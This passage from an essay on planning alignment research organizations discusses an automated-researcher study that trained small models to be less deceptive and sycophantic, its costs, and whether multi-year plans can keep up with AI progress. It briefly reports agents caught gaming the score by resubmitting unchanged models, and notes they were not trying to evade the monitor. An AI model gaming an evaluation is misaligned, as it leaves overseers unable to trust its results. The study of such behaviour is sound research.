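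Other parts of alignment work are much easier to plan. A dataset of conversations in which models deceived users can have a target size, a labeling standard and a release date. A team can promise an evaluation suite that covers 20 kinds of failure and gives similar scores when another laboratory runs it. Interpretability software, which lets researchers inspect a model's internal calculations, can support a stated list of models and run at a stated speed. Researchers don't yet know whether the calculations it displays explain a model's behavior, so the milestones should cover only the software, and its users should work out the explanations.

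### Automated researchers on ten measurable failures

Automated researchers have done well on alignment problems that come with a score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten such problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents had to train small open models (about 2 to 7 billion parameters) to do these things less.

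For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program posted the score for all the agents to see. The rules forbade training on benchmark questions or copying a stronger model's behavior.

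Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap to perfect performance that it closed. Raising a model's honesty from 60 to 90 percent, for example, closes 75 percent of the gap. They combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalizes a method for doing poorly on any one of them. A method that closes 80, 80 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks gets a combined score of 40 percent, compared with an ordinary average of 57. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

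Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held in Petri, an open-source tool that tests models in simulated conversations.

The comparison with people is less impressive than it first looks. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the deception gap, while six human proposals closed an average of 20 percent. It also says that the best AI method was only 20 percent better than the best human one. The 28 people had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and treat the result as evidence that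 agents can find promising methods for people to refine.

The low cost matters more for anyone planning a research organization. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips they train on. One person working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour would cost $1,200.

In a second experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is weaker evidence than the tests on unseen benchmarks, because Sonnet was trying to raise the same Petri score that the study reported.

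A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the study's best reported methods came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's blog version had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's change from "reliably" to "well-characterized" makes the claim more accurate.

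All of this depended on benchmarks that other people had built. When the agents worked toward a single benchmark, their improvement didn't carry over to others. They would have had no score to raise for a failure that nobody has learned to measure. In a 2026 paper that Chen and colleagues cite, Bowkis, Irving, Irving's co-founder Jacob Pfau and others argue that automated research is most dangerous on questions where people can't reliably recognize its mistakes. Resolution plans to work on many such questions.

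### Can a multi-year plan keep up with AI?

An FRO that starts in 2027 with a five-year term would finish in 2032. *You should delay engineering-heavy research*, a post by an AI safety researcher from around the start of 2025, compares engineering-heavy projects to a space probe launched today, which a later probe with a better engine might overtake. If AI halves the time needed for coding each year, a project that starts two years later will need only a quarter of the engineering time. The researcher judged that half of the papers they had worked on in 2024 were mistimed. One, on attacks that extract a model's hidden instructions, used models that were already out of date.

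But a research team, unlike a probe with its engine, can change its tools midway. Suppose a project needs four years of coding at today's speed, and that speed doubles at the start of each year. A team that started now and kept its original methods would finish after four years, and one that waited two years before starting would finish after three. A team that started now and adopted each improvement would finish after two years and three months. Waiting would save more than half the wages but give users the tool nine months later, so the argument for delay is strongest for work that nobody needs soon.

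Shared tools may also become more valuable as AI improves. If every method in Chen and colleagues' study was tested on three to five benchmarks, the study produced between 4,800 and 8,000 scores, far more than a few human researchers would have needed. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that checking ideas is becoming the bottleneck in science as agents produce more of them, and that agents need datasets prepared for their use. IFP expects data collected for specialized scientific models to remain useful even if general-purpose models replace the specialized ones. But heavily used tests soon become easy for models, and somebody has to write new ones.

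Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that people can develop a research program partway and then direct AI systems to continue it. If so, Resolution's theory might be useful even if it is unfinished. In the comments, Nikola Jurkovic replied that whoever controls the AI researchers has to choose to pursue the idea. Charbel-Raphaël thought that short timelines still cut the value of such research by perhaps a factor of ten, because the same people could be working on existing systems. Gillen, who works on agent foundations, writes that the field is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon.

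A three-to-seven-year plan is too slow for developing an AI ability that companies are already improving, which is why ARIA canceled its planned organization. It is also too slow if the results apply to only one generation of models, or if almost all the work is coding that can wait. A new method for reducing sycophancy on public benchmarks would have at least the first of these problems. A long plan makes more sense if the work includes steps that AI can't speed up much, such as collecting measurements, building instruments or persuading maintainers to adopt new code. It also helps if the tool works with many models and the team can release a useful version within a year.

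Funders can commit money for longer than any one plan lasts, as the Lean FRO's six-month roadmaps show. A team building an evaluation suite could have five years of funding, publish its first tests after nine months, and replace tests as models master them. Donors who aren't sure how fast AI will improve also have a reason to support slower work. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that donors should weigh both how likely each scenario is and how much their money could achieve in it. If a project would be worth ten times as much in a slow scenario with a 20 percent chance as in a fast one with an 80 percent chance, the slow scenario would account for more than 70 percent of the project's expected value.
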